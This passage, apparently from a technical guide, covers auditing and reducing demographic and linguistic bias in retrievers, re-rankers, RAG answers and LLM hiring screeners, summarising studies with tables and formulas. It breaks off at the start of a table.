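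For political news, people disagree about what serves the searcher. Someone who asks how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate presumably wants articles about that, and forcing a balance might make the results less useful. Tang and colleagues worry that results that confirm people's views contribute to polarization. They did not measure effects on readers, and one exchanged article every few searches is a weak influence, though it could add up for someone who searches every day. Whatever balance the operator aims for, an auditor should treat a drop in relevance for one side as a fault.

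### Misspelled, informal and non-native queries

People who write in a second language, have dyslexia or type in a hurry also write differently from the text that retrievers handle best. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from four public datasets and searched with two dense retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed. They measured recall at 5, here the share of the top five passages that contain the answer. Random typing errors lowered recall by 18.5% on average, and translating the questions into Afrikaans and back lowered it by 19.6%. More polite wording lowered it by only 6.5%. The largest single drop, 40.4%, came from informal wording with Contriever on MS MARCO.

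The back-translated questions are the closest of these to non-native English, but back-translation can also corrupt names. In one published example, HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey", so a retriever could miss the right page because of the misspelled name rather than the grammar. The informal rewrites were also much longer than the originals, because phrases such as "I'm kinda curious!" add words without adding information. An auditor can address both problems by keeping names and numbers unchanged in the rewrites and adding a neutral phrase of equal length to a control version.

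Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, did protect them. They rewrote 400 questions about people's emails in synthetic Indian, Singapore, Nigerian and Black South African English. Across the four varieties combined, the share of questions for which the right email was missing from the top five results rose by only 0.9 percentage points, although the final answers suffered more. The task was fairly easy, since half of the inboxes held no more than 273 emails. The retriever was SPLADE, which weights individual words instead of comparing one vector per text, so the result doesn't show that dense retrievers are equally robust. Deliberately ungrammatical English had no significant effect on whether SPLADE found the email.

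These results suggest that misspelled words, especially names, harm retrieval more than unusual grammar does. That would also fit the dialect results, since the synthetic questions contained many respellings. This remains a hypothesis until someone varies spelling and grammar separately in real questions from the people concerned. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) started from real user prompts and found that less fluent English led to clearly worse answers, but it tested language models without a retriever.

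### Everyday words and other languages

A good average can hide very poor results for people who don't know the technical terms. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026) used 900 questions to test a search of official farming advice in Bengali. A dense retriever using Google's Gemini embeddings put the right passage in the top ten for 46% of all questions, but for 97% of formally worded questions about pesticides and other safety matters and 9% of farmers' colloquial questions. For those two types of question, BM25's figures were 54% and 52% respectively.

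Reza and colleagues attribute the difference in the dense retriever's results between the two sets of questions entirely to style, but the sets also differ in content. Farmers described what they saw, such as yellowing leaves, while the advice was filed under the name of the disease. The safety questions often contained the exact name of a product or crop variety. The farmers' searches fail whatever the cause, but writing each question in both a formal and a colloquial version would show how much of the difference is due to style alone.

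The embedding model's settings affected the results even more than the choice of method. Gemini's model has separate settings for encoding queries and documents. When Reza and colleagues used a general similarity setting instead, the overall success rate fell from 46% to 6%. An auditor who uses the same model with different settings could easily blame the model for a problem with the test.

BM25's advantage reverses when the questions and documents are in different languages. With English questions and Bengali documents, its success rate was 0.4%, because the two share almost no words, while the dense retriever's was 42.5%. Dense retrieval may not be enough for less widely supported languages. *MargEmbed-Akan* (2026) reports that retrievers available in 2023 found English passages far better when questions in Twi, a language of Ghana, were first translated into English. So translation can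 help a great deal between languages, even though it did little for dialect in the stronger retrievers. The study also tests Twi typed without its special letters ɛ and ɔ, a variation that an audit based on carefully edited text would miss.

### Writers at a disadvantage

Language and style also affect how easily other people can find what someone has written. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined several Wikipedia articles into one long document, as on a newspaper page, and compared its embedding with that of each article. They tried the articles in every order, so differences between positions don't come from the articles themselves. These are the average cosine similarities for three-article documents with mGTE, one of the two models they tested:

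| Languages, in order | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Chinese only | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| German only | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Italian only | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Korean only | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Hindi only | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| German, English, English | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

When the articles are in German, the first dominates the document's embedding and the other two contribute far less. English articles keep most of their influence in any position, even after a German one. Someone searching for the second article might therefore not find it if the page is in German, but would if the page is in English.

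Schuhmacher and colleagues describe this as a disadvantage for lower-resource languages, those with less text available for training, but their results don't fit that description well. They class German and Italian as high-resource, yet in mGTE both fare as badly as Korean and Hindi. In the other model, jina-v3, the second article loses 0.28 in English, 0.30 in Korean and 0.46 in German. An auditor should therefore test each language in the database instead of relying on such categories. The study measured only similarity and ran no searches, so it is unknown how many places an article would lose in search results. The problem can't arise between articles if the system encodes each one separately, which is easy to check.

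Writing style has had a similar effect. In an early study, *Writing Style Matters* (Cao, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote Wikipedia passages in nine styles, and ten retrievers ranked the versions by similarity to a question. Most of the newer embedding models ranked informal versions with emojis and slang below other versions of about the same length. The study's unfairness score multiplies the range of the styles' average ranks by their standard deviation, so it is zero if all styles do equally well and about 26 if they always rank in the same order. The score was 19.3 for gte-Qwen2, 1.4 for LLM2Vec and 1.1 for BM25.

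When the question was informal, most models ranked the informal passage higher. A person who writes casually may therefore see more casual documents, which could be easier to read or less reliable, depending on the database. These models are now old, and some may have been trained on the well-known dataset that the passages came from. That could help explain why gte-Qwen2 almost always ranked the original Wikipedia text first. An auditor can repeat the test on a current model with private documents, which no model has been trained on.

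## Testing re-rankers and language models that use the results

A retriever's ranking often goes through another step before a decision. A re-ranker may reorder it, or a language model may read the retrieved profiles and recommend a few people to the recruiter. Either can cancel, preserve or worsen a bias in the retriever, so auditing the retriever alone doesn't show whether the whole system is fair.

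Suppose a database holds 200 equally qualified drivers from each of two groups, and the retriever selects 60 from group A and 40 from group B. A language model then decides whom to recommend:

| Share the model recommends | A drivers recommended | B drivers recommended | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of A, 60% of B | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 40% of A, 40% of B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 40% of A, 30% of B | 24 | 12 | 0.5 |

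The overall ratio is the retriever's ratio multiplied by the model's. In the first row, the retriever's 40/60 (0.67) times the model's 60/40 (1.5) gives 1. But the model can select only from the 40 B drivers it receives, so the balanced total doesn't help the other 160, some of whom would have made the list if the retriever had treated both groups alike.

### Measuring every stage on the same scale

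Each stage selects something, so an auditor can compare the stages by recording who or what is left after each one. Their raw outputs can't be compared, because a retriever produces cosine similarities, a cross-encoder produces relevance scores on its own scale, and a language model produces text.

The simplest way to test a re-ranker is to save the retriever's list and re-rank it twice, changing one profile's identity signal the second time. Because the list is fixed, any rank shift comes from the re-ranker. Repeating the test on the whole system then includes the retriever's effect.

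Dutta (2026), in *Auditing and Mitigating Demographic Bias in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems*, proposes dividing the re-ranker's bias by the retriever's, so that a value above 1 means amplification. This ratio can be misleading when the shifts are small. If the average shift grows from 0.1 to 0.5 places, the ratio is 5, though hardly anyone would notice the difference. The two stages also have different scales, since a profile can fall thousands of places in a full database but at most 249 in a list of 250. Counting the profiles from each group that cross the cut-off at each stage is safer.

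In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) apply the balance score described earlier to a question-answering system's database, to the top document for each question, and to the language model's answers with and without documents. For gender, a text only about women scores 1, a text only about men scores −1, and a text about both or neither scores 0.

### How the biases combine

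Kim and colleagues used 145 questions about public figures for which either a man or a woman could be a correct answer, such as one asking for a famous athlete who broke several records. They also used 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. A score of −1 on these means always choosing the liberal answer.

They started with GTE-base, an embedding model with 109 million parameters, and trained it to prefer documents about women in one task and documents with conservative views in the other. They made 60 versions for each task by varying how long they trained the model and how much of the network they changed. They then chose 20 versions per task that covered the whole range of bias and connected each to six language models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Every system retrieved one document per question.

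The bias of the answers rose roughly in a straight line with the bias of the retrieved documents:

$$R=s\,E+L+\varepsilon$$

*R* is the bias of the whole system, *E* is the bias of the documents the embedding model retrieves, and *L* is the bias of the language model without documents. The sensitivity *s* is how much *R* changes when *E* rises by 1. Kim and colleagues call ε noise and attribute it to factors such as the quality and relevance of the documents.

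Take the gender task with Llama 8B. On its own, the model leaned towards men (*L* = −0.52), and so did the original embedding model (*E* = −0.25). Together they scored −0.62. The system came out balanced when *E* was 0.38. Raising *E* by 0.63 therefore raised *R* by 0.62, so *s* is about 0.98 and ε must be about 0.15:

$$0.98\times(-0.25)-0.52+0.15\approx-0.62$$

$$0.98\times0.38-0.52+0.15\approx0$$

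The same calculation for politics gives very different values. Each row uses only two reported points, so *s* and ε are approximate:

| Language model and task | *L* | *R* with original embedding model | *E* that gives balance | *s* | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, gender | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Llama 8B, politics | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 405B, politics | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
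| Gemma 27B, politics | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A term as large as 0.77 is too large to call "noise". For Llama 405B, it almost cancels the model's own political lean, which suggests that the model mostly follows a document when given one. The instructions may contribute to this, because the political prompt asks for the best answer based on the document when there is one, and otherwise just for the best answer. Whatever the cause, auditors can't measure *E* and *L* separately and add them up. They have to run the complete system with several mixes of documents to find *s* and ε.

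### Making the retriever lean the other way

The language models were themselves biased towards men, so an unbiased embedding model would not have balanced the gender answers. For the three Llama models and Gemma 27B, the answers were balanced only when *E* was between 0.32 and 0.38. At 0.38, for example, the top document might be only about a woman for 60% of the questions, only about a man for 22%, and about both or neither for the rest.

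This reverse-biasing barely reduced search quality on the gender task. On seven public search benchmarks, the NDCG of the first result was between 0.519 and 0.528 for the versions that produced balance, compared with 0.526 for the original. On the political task it fell as low as 0.481. These benchmarks cover subjects such as COVID-19 and finance, so they don't measure whether the documents retrieved for the gender questions were still as relevant. Kim and colleagues also tried choosing at random among the top few documents, but this barely changed the bias because most of those documents were biased in the same direction.

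The main argument for reverse-biasing an embedding model is that a chatbot's user reads the answer, not the list of documents, so the answer is what should be balanced. Retraining a small embedding model also takes far less compute than retraining a language model with 405 billion parameters. The obvious objection is that this makes one component biased on purpose. If the same embedding model also runs an ordinary search page, its users will see lopsided results. In a search for candidates, it would rank some people lower because of their group, which is what a counterfactual test is meant to detect.

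The correction also depends on the language model. An embedding model tuned to balance Llama 8B on politics has an *E* of 0.40. With Llama 405B, the table's values predict a system bias of 1.00 × 0.40 − 0.81 + 0.77, or 0.36 towards conservative answers. Changing language models is less risky for gender, where the balance points are close together. Still, a company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed its language model. Kim and colleagues found that small changes in the make-up of the database mattered less.

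Opposite leanings on different questions can cancel out, as with any balance score. The labels are also uncertain, especially for politics. Kim and colleagues used a language model to judge the documents' leanings, and it agreed with human judges 60% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 64% of the time.

### Several documents, and questions the model won't answer

Most systems give the language model more than one document. Zhao and colleagues therefore extend the formula to *k* documents, with a separate weight for each position:

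$$R=\sum_{p=1}^{k}w_pE_p+L+\varepsilon$$

One study varied the leaning of the documents at each position, fitted a weight for each position, and used the weights to predict the results for combinations left out of the fitting. The predictions explained 90% to 99% of the variation on political questions. They were less reliable on gender questions, explaining only 40% for Gemma with five documents. The first documents had the most influence on Llama's answers, while Qwen's answers to political questions depended more evenly on all the documents. The same documents in a different order can therefore lead to different answers.

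Retrieval reduced Llama's political bias but increased its gender bias. Its political score moved from −0.72 without documents to −0.30 with one document, because the database was balanced and the retriever leaned only slightly to the left. Its gender score was almost balanced without retrieval, at −0.07, but moved to −0.80 when Llama was combined with the retriever, which also scored −0.80.

Refusals can make these scores misleading, because a refusal counts as zero. Dividing each of Gemma's scores by the share of questions it answered gives a different picture:

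| Gemma's task and documents | Score over all questions | Share answered | Score over answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, none | −0.10 | 11% | −0.91 |
| Politics, one | −0.17 | 84.5% | −0.20 |
| Gender, none | −0.03 | 3.2% | −1 |
| Gender, one | −0.67 | 85.5% | −0.79 |
| Gender, five | −0.42 | 46.4% | −0.90 |

Over all the political questions, retrieval seems to make Gemma slightly more biased. Among the questions it answered, Gemma leaned left much less with a document. Without documents, Gemma answered only seven of the 220 gender questions and chose the man every time. Gender bias appears to fall when Gemma gets five documents instead of one, but only because it refused more often. The questions a model answers may not be typical of the full set, so the last column isn't a clean comparison either. An audit should report both scores, along with the share of questions answered.

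### Whether adding retrieval makes answers less fair

According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of the early work, which began in 2024, Hu and colleagues found that even a small amount of biased material could noticeably affect a model's answers, and that seemingly unbiased documents could still weaken its safety training. Wu and colleagues examined the parts of such systems and found that the retriever and the language model contributed most to the bias.

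Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, tested 16 language models with and without documents. Some of their questions can't be answered from the facts given. For example, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model has to say which of them is the secretary. The correct answer is "unknown". The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that reverse the stereotype. The models received ten documents from a stereotyped collection, a collection with the stereotypes reversed, or a mixture of the two. These are some of the scores for gender:

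| Language model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.8 | 14.0 | 0.6 | −4.5 |
| Qwen 72B, instruction-tuned | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias score of all 16 models, and for ten of them the confidence intervals before and after did not overlap. A model that seems fair on its own can therefore give biased answers when given biased documents. The effect was much smaller when the question contained the facts needed to answer it.

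The evidence that retrieval itself causes bias is weaker. With the mixed collection, the score rose for eight models and fell for the other eight. The documents were also single sentences, such as a claim that women can't drive, and most came from datasets built to study bias. A company's database would normally contain far fewer claims like that. With o4-mini, even reversed stereotypes raised the score, so the test needs a control with neutral documents.

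The share of stereotyped documents retrieved is not enough to predict the answers. With GPT-3.5, BM25 retrieved the smallest share of the three retrievers (46%) but led to the highest score (17.4), while Contriever retrieved the largest share (59%) and led to a score of 9.8. The documents' content and relevance to the question may matter as much as their number.

### Following an identity signal through the system

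The studies above changed the documents, but Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues (2026) changed the query in *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They added 21 identity terms, such as "Black" or "elderly", to 100 short texts, retrieved four online comments for each version, and asked three small language models whether the text was positive, negative or neutral.

In 29% of the 2,100 pairs, the added term changed how many of the four comments were toxic. The final answer changed in 30% of pairs for Llama 3B, 18% for Mistral 7B and 33% for Nemotron 8B. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that Llama passes on the retriever's bias, Mistral absorbs much of it and Nemotron amplifies it.

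These labels don't hold up, because the two rates measure different things. A change in the number of toxic comments is not the same event as a change in the final answer. Splitting the pairs by whether the toxic count changed gives a better idea of what each model did:

| Language model | Answer changed when the toxic count changed | Answer changed when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 27% | 32% |
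| Mistral 7B | 22% | 16% |
| Nemotron 8B | 23% | 37% |

Mistral, which was supposed to buffer the retriever's changes, was the only model that changed its answer more often when the toxic count had changed. Nemotron changed its answer less often in those cases, so its high overall rate doesn't show that it amplified the retriever's changes. But retrieval may have affected the answers in ways the toxic count doesn't measure, since the retriever can replace four comments with four different ones that are equally toxic.

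The language models also saw the identity term in the query, so they could have reacted to it directly. An auditor can separate the two routes with four runs:

1. The original query with its own documents.
2. The original query with the documents retrieved for the altered query.
3. The altered query with the original documents.
4. The altered query with its own documents.

Comparing runs 1 and 2 shows the effect of the documents, and comparing runs 1 and 3 shows the model's direct reaction to the term. Repeating run 1 shows how often the answer changes by chance. As in other counterfactual tests, the auditor also needs a control word.

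In a second experiment, Oliveira and colleagues added a re-ranker that uses links between passages to choose five of the 20 passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They measured the overlap between the passages for the original and altered questions as the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct passages across both lists. The overlap averaged 0.33 without the re-ranker and 0.30 with it. By their measure, the answers changed substantially in about 64.5% of question pairs with or without the re-ranker, although Llama 3B did slightly worse with it.

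The published answers show how one term can dominate a search. One question was what people pay for even though it is a waste of money. Nemotron first answered with Amway, a sales company. When the question included the word "Hispanic", the system retrieved passages about Hispanic identity, and Nemotron's example of waste became the promotion of a term for Hispanic people.

This experiment comes closest to testing a retriever, a re-ranker and a language model in one pipeline. But it measures overlap for the first two stages and the similarity of answers for the third, so it can't show which stage adds the most bias. It also leaves out cross-encoders, the usual kind of re-ranker. Dutta writes that no earlier work has traced bias from embeddings through cross-encoders to language models, and plans such a study on police reports. Dutta expects the bias to grow at each stage, but the proposal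 has no results for the later stages yet.

### Language models as screeners

In hiring, the last automated stage may be a language model that reads each retrieved profile and decides whether to recommend an interview. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested this step without a retriever. The models answered "yes" or "no" for pairs of applicants who differed only in their names. The study tested 14 models for race and 13 for gender, all released between May 2023 and April 2026.

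The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, output "yes" for applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than for those with Black names, and for men 1.9 points more often than for women. Nine of the 13 newer models tested for race significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and ten of the 12 tested for gender significantly favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. The rest showed no significant gap.

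The study attributes this shift to changes in how developers train models after pretraining. That explanation is plausible, but the study tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare versions of the same model with different training. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 15% of the race pairs. The study had no control pairs with two names from the same group, so some of those differences may reflect sensitivity to any change of name.

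The relative size of a gap also depends on how many people the model accepts. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.8 points, and accepted about 25% of applicants. That implies rates of roughly 22% for men and 28% for women, an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. The same gap in a model that accepts 90% of applicants would give a ratio of about 0.94.

A screener can therefore favour Black applicants, whereas the retrievers in Wilson and Caliskan's main experiments more often favoured white names. But these results come from separate studies with different names and jobs, so they don't show what would happen if a company combined the two systems. Opposite biases may also not cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap among the newer models and output "yes" for about 43.5% of Black and 40.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 1.07. If a retriever selected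 Black candidates at 0.67 times the rate of white candidates, adding this screener would raise the overall ratio only to about 0.72.

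## Reducing the bias and checking the cost

A company that finds bias in its search can replace the embedding model, change the text before encoding it, retrain a model or reorder the results. It makes sense to start with changes that need no retraining and no record of anyone's gender or ethnicity. Each remedy addresses a particular fairness criterion and may not improve the others, so the company has to measure more than the problem it set out to fix.

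### Choosing another embedding model

Switching models can reduce bias without making the search worse. In the Malt benchmark, the model that was best at finding suitable freelancers also showed little bias towards either gender. Switching mainly helps with counterfactual invariance, because models differ in how far they move a profile when one signal changes. Since vectors from two models aren't comparable, the company has to encode its whole database again and then repeat the audit.

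Published scores are a poor guide to which model to choose. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) replaced the names of people and countries in film summaries in 20 ways. Across 14 models, the average cosine similarity between the versions' vectors ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. Models use different similarity scales, so these figures don't show which model would move a document furthest when a name changes. The company can choose better by running two or three candidate models on its own job orders and comparing rank shifts and search quality.

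Changing the embedding model also does little to correct bias in the labels used to train a later stage. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, compared nine models on FairCVdb, a synthetic dataset of 24,000 candidate profiles, each with a fair suitability score and a second score with a deliberate gender bias. They trained small neural networks to predict the biased score from the embedding of a short biography and from facts such as education and experience. Women made up 51 of the top 100 candidates in the test set when ranked by the fair scores. The networks' top 100 contained between 19 and 25 women, whichever embedding model they used.

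### Removing names and gender markers

If a system deletes names from all profiles before encoding them, two profiles that differ only in the name become identical and get the same score, so the system automatically passes a name-swap test. The open questions are whether the search still works and which other signals remain.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested how removing names affects quality, though not in hiring. They used language models to delete the names of people, places and organizations. In one test, they wrote ten sets of three short texts: a query, a text with the same meaning but other names, and a text with a different meaning but the same names. With the names left in, 13 of the 14 embedding models did worse than chance at identifying the matching text. Without names, all 14 were nearly perfect. Because the texts were written to make names misleading, the test shows that names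 can cause errors but doesn't measure how often they do.

Their second test is closer to normal use. People had rated 1,600 machine-written summaries for relevance, and the embedding models scored the same summaries by their similarity to human-written ones. Deleting names raised the rank correlation between the ratings and the similarity scores for 13 of the 14 models. It rose from 0.262 to 0.344 for all-mpnet-base-v2 but only from 0.366 to 0.382 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and it fell from 0.359 to 0.322 for voyage-3-lite. The method would need changes before a recruiter used it, because the organizations named in a résumé are mostly former employers, and the places show who lives near the depot.

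The same instructions required the language models to keep words such as "he" and "she", so their output would still reveal a candidate's gender. FairCVdb also contains "scrubbed" biographies without names, pronouns or titles. In the study by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, a classifier identified gender correctly for 97% to 99.5% of candidates with the original biographies and for 75% to 80% with the scrubbed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier also used facts about education and experience, so some of the accuracy above 50% on scrubbed biographies may have come from those facts and not from the text.

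Ethnic background is just as hard to remove. *Beyond the Name* tested nine language models on 620 résumés, made from 20 base résumés with 31 versions each. The versions differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests. None had a name, and all listed English as the only language. The models identified the intended background in 76% of cases overall. They were always right when the cue was explicit, and right in 9% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, when it was subtle. An employer could delete the section, but would lose any information it contains about a candidate's suitability.

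However, when the same nine models scored the résumés for suitability, the common difference in score between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. That is reassuring for those models, but even a small difference can change a ranking, so a retriever needs its own test.

Gender information in training data can also increase bias. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a system that matches résumés with jobs. When the researchers put gender back into its training data, the gender gap in its rankings grew by about 10%, or by about 6% when they also trained it on incorrect matches that were harder to spot. They suspect the cause is that 72% of the résumés in the data came from men. A company that removes gender from live profiles should also remove it from the training examples.

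Deleting gendered words doesn't always reduce bias in the content of search results. In a pilot experiment, Rekabsaz and colleagues removed these words from queries and passages before ranking the passages, and the results were no fairer.

### Training a model to ignore gender

Adversarial training tries to remove the signals that scrubbing leaves behind. A network first turns its input into an internal vector **z**, and two smaller parts read that vector. One predicts what the company wants to know, such as suitability. The other, the adversary, predicts gender. The combined loss is

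$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}$$

Ordinary training on this loss would make **z** better at revealing gender. A gradient reversal layer between **z** and the adversary prevents that. It passes **z** through unchanged, but when training sends corrections back through the network, it flips their sign. With a learning rate η, the weights θ that produce **z** then change as follows:

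$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

The adversary keeps improving at predicting gender, while the rest of the network changes to make that prediction harder and the suitability prediction better. λ sets how much weight hiding gender has in training. If the adversary ends up predicting gender no better than chance, it may be too weak, so an auditor should train a new classifier on the finished vectors to check whether they still reveal gender.

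Rekabsaz and colleagues applied this to small BERT re-rankers in 2021. Their adversary predicted whether a query and passage contained gendered content, and they judged the results by NFaiRR, the neutrality score described earlier, on 215 socially sensitive queries. They saved 80 versions of the larger re-ranker, with different strengths and amounts of training:

| Version of the re-ranker | NFaiRR | MRR | NDCG |
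|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.854 | 0.216 | 0.252 |
| Chosen for fairness and quality equally | 0.900 | 0.215 | 0.258 |
| Chosen for fairness alone | 0.931 | 0.160 | 0.197 |

The loss of quality depended largely on which saved version of the model the researchers picked. The fairest version lost about a quarter of its MRR, while the compromise version achieved more than half of the fairness gain with no significant loss of quality.

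The 2026 study by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys asks whether adversarial training can replace scrubbing. These are averages over the nine embedding models. The last two columns show how many of the 100 best candidates by the fair scores also reached the network's top 100:

| Biographies and training | Impact ratio in the top 100 | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary | 0.28 | 93% | 40% |
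| Original, adversarial | 0.55 | 91% | 61% |
| Scrubbed, ordinary | 0.75 | 82% | 66% |
| Scrubbed, adversarial | 0.76 | 88% | 69% |

Adversarial training helped with all nine models on the original biographies, but scrubbing alone improved the impact ratio more. Combining the two found more of the best men and women but hardly changed the ratio. On scrubbed text, the effect depended on the model. Adversarial training raised the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.89 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.67 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

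A company should therefore scrub first and add adversarial training only if a test on its own data shows a benefit. Both remedies were tested here in a network that scores candidates, so the figures don't apply directly to a retriever that ranks by cosine similarity.

### Penalizing biased documents

Another way to retrain a model is to put the fairness measure into its loss. Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri, in *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*, do this for search results that should be balanced in content. Their starting point is a common loss for training rankers, which compares a right answer *d*⁺ with a wrong answer *d*⁻:

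$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;m-s(d^{+})+s(d^{-})\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the right answer's score *s* leads by the margin *m*. The penalty adds λΨ(*d*) to each score during training, where Ψ measures how one-sided a passage is about gender. This changes the margin to

$$m'=m-\lambda\Psi(d^{+})+\lambda\Psi(d^{-})$$

With *m* = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, a neutral right answer must outscore a neutral wrong answer by 0.4 and a one-sided wrong answer (Ψ = 1) by 0.5, so training pushes the one-sided wrong answer further down. A one-sided right answer must outscore a neutral wrong answer by only 0.3, so training raises it less. A reward for neutral passages works the same way with the opposite sign.

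As printed, Ψ is 1 for a passage that mentions only women and −1 for one that mentions only men, so the penalty would favour passages about men. Using the absolute value of Ψ would match the description in the text. Anyone who reuses the method should check the code.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues tested six variants on the 215 sensitive queries. The title refers to dense rankers, but the models are re-rankers. These are the changes in the top ten for a small BERT model, relative to ordinary training:

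| Variant | MRR | Lean towards men (ARaB) | Neutrality (NFaiRR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on wrong answers | −3.5% | −13% | +1.8% |
| Penalty on right answers | +10.7% | −61% | +8.2% |
| Penalty on both | +8.8% | −46% | +12.0% |
| Reward for wrong answers | −16.0% | −95% | +10.6% |
| Reward for right answers | −5.4% | −85% | +8.7% |
| Reward for both | +10.8% | −45% | +9.6% |

The losses of 3.5% and 5.4% in MRR were not statistically significant, but the other four changes were. Rewarding neutral wrong answers almost eliminated the lean towards men but reduced quality the most. Penalizing both kinds of answer gave the best NFaiRR and improved MRR, but left more than half of the lean. The best variant therefore depends on the fairness measure used.

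It isn't clear why quality sometimes rose. Perhaps the right answers to these queries tend to be neutral, so favoring neutral passages also helps find them. The improvement is small in absolute terms, since the original MRR was only 0.18, and it might not appear with other queries.

### Reordering the finished list

A company can reorder the candidates its models return without changing the models. This works with any model and can correct a skew whatever its cause. But the company needs to know each candidate's group and use it in the ranking, which raises the legal questions covered in the next section.

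Geyik and colleagues published an algorithm that LinkedIn used for this. The user sets a target share *p* for each group, and the algorithm fills the list from the top. For place *k*:

1. Check whether any group has fewer than *p* × *k* candidates so far, rounded down. If so, add the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that fall short.
2. If no group falls short, add the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has fewer than *p* × *k* candidates, rounded up.

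Take the ten equally qualified drivers from earlier, in the order A A B A A B A B B B, with scores from 0.90 down to 0.81. With a target of one half for each group, the first five steps are:

| Place | Minimum for each group | Already placed | Added | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | A, 0.90 | highest score |
| 2 | 1 | one A | B, 0.88 | B is below its minimum |
| 3 | 1 | one A, one B | A, 0.89 | highest score |
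| 4 | 2 | two A, one B | B, 0.85 | B is below its minimum |
| 5 | 2 | two A, two B | A, 0.87 | highest score |

The result is strict alternation, A B A B A B A B A B. This order has the best possible NDKL but still gives group B a lower impact ratio and less exposure than group A, as the earlier comparison of criteria showed.

The list fails the counterfactual test too. The A driver with a score of 0.86 was fifth before the correction and is now seventh. If his record listed him as B, he would be fourth and would get a call.

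A single fixed order isn't enough to give groups equal exposure. Singh and Joachims calculate the probability of putting each candidate in each position, choosing the probabilities that give the best results while keeping exposure equal. For the ten drivers, it is enough to toss a coin before each search to decide whether an A driver or a B driver comes first, and then alternate the groups. Over many searches, both average exposure and top-five selection rates even out.

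LinkedIn tested its algorithm for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users of its recruiting product. The target for each gender was its share of all candidates who matched the search. The proportion of searches in which both genders reached their minimum at every list length rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100, the more underrepresented gender rose from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. The numbers of messages recruiters sent and positive replies did not change significantly, with differences of no more than 1%. LinkedIn extended the algorithm to all users.

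This is still unusually strong evidence, because it comes from real recruiters using a live product. But total messages don't show whether recruiters contacted more women or hired better people. The target also depends on who matches the search, so if the search criteria exclude many qualified women, the algorithm reproduces women's low share of the matches.

With four or more groups, the algorithm can miss a group's minimum. Geyik and colleagues also published a version that can revise earlier placements and always meets the minimums.

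### Reordering documents for a chatbot

In a RAG system, the group balance of the documents matters less than that of the answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore choose documents by their predicted effect on the answers. The method, called FARO, uses the position weights described earlier, which estimate how strongly a document at each place sways a particular language model. It then adjusts the relevance of each document for each place:

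$$\text{adjusted relevance}=\text{relevance}-\frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a$$

Here |*Q*| is the number of questions, *w*ₚ is the weight of position *p*, and *a* is 1 for a document about a woman and −1 for one about a man. The number μ sets the direction and strength of the correction. With 220 questions, a weight of 0.5 and μ = −20, a document about a woman gains 0.045 and one about a man loses the same amount. A woman's biography with a relevance of 0.80 would then rank above a man's with 0.82.

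FARO tries 81 values of μ. For each value, it finds each question's best assignment of documents to positions. It keeps the most relevant solution whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and 0.1. Unlike reverse-biasing the embedding model, this leaves the retriever unchanged for other uses.

The predicted bias always met the limit, but the bias measured in the answers met it in only 17 of 24 settings. These are examples. Relevance is 1 if the system keeps the most similar documents among 20 candidates and 0 if it picks the least similar:

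| Task, language model and number of documents | Bias before | Bias after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
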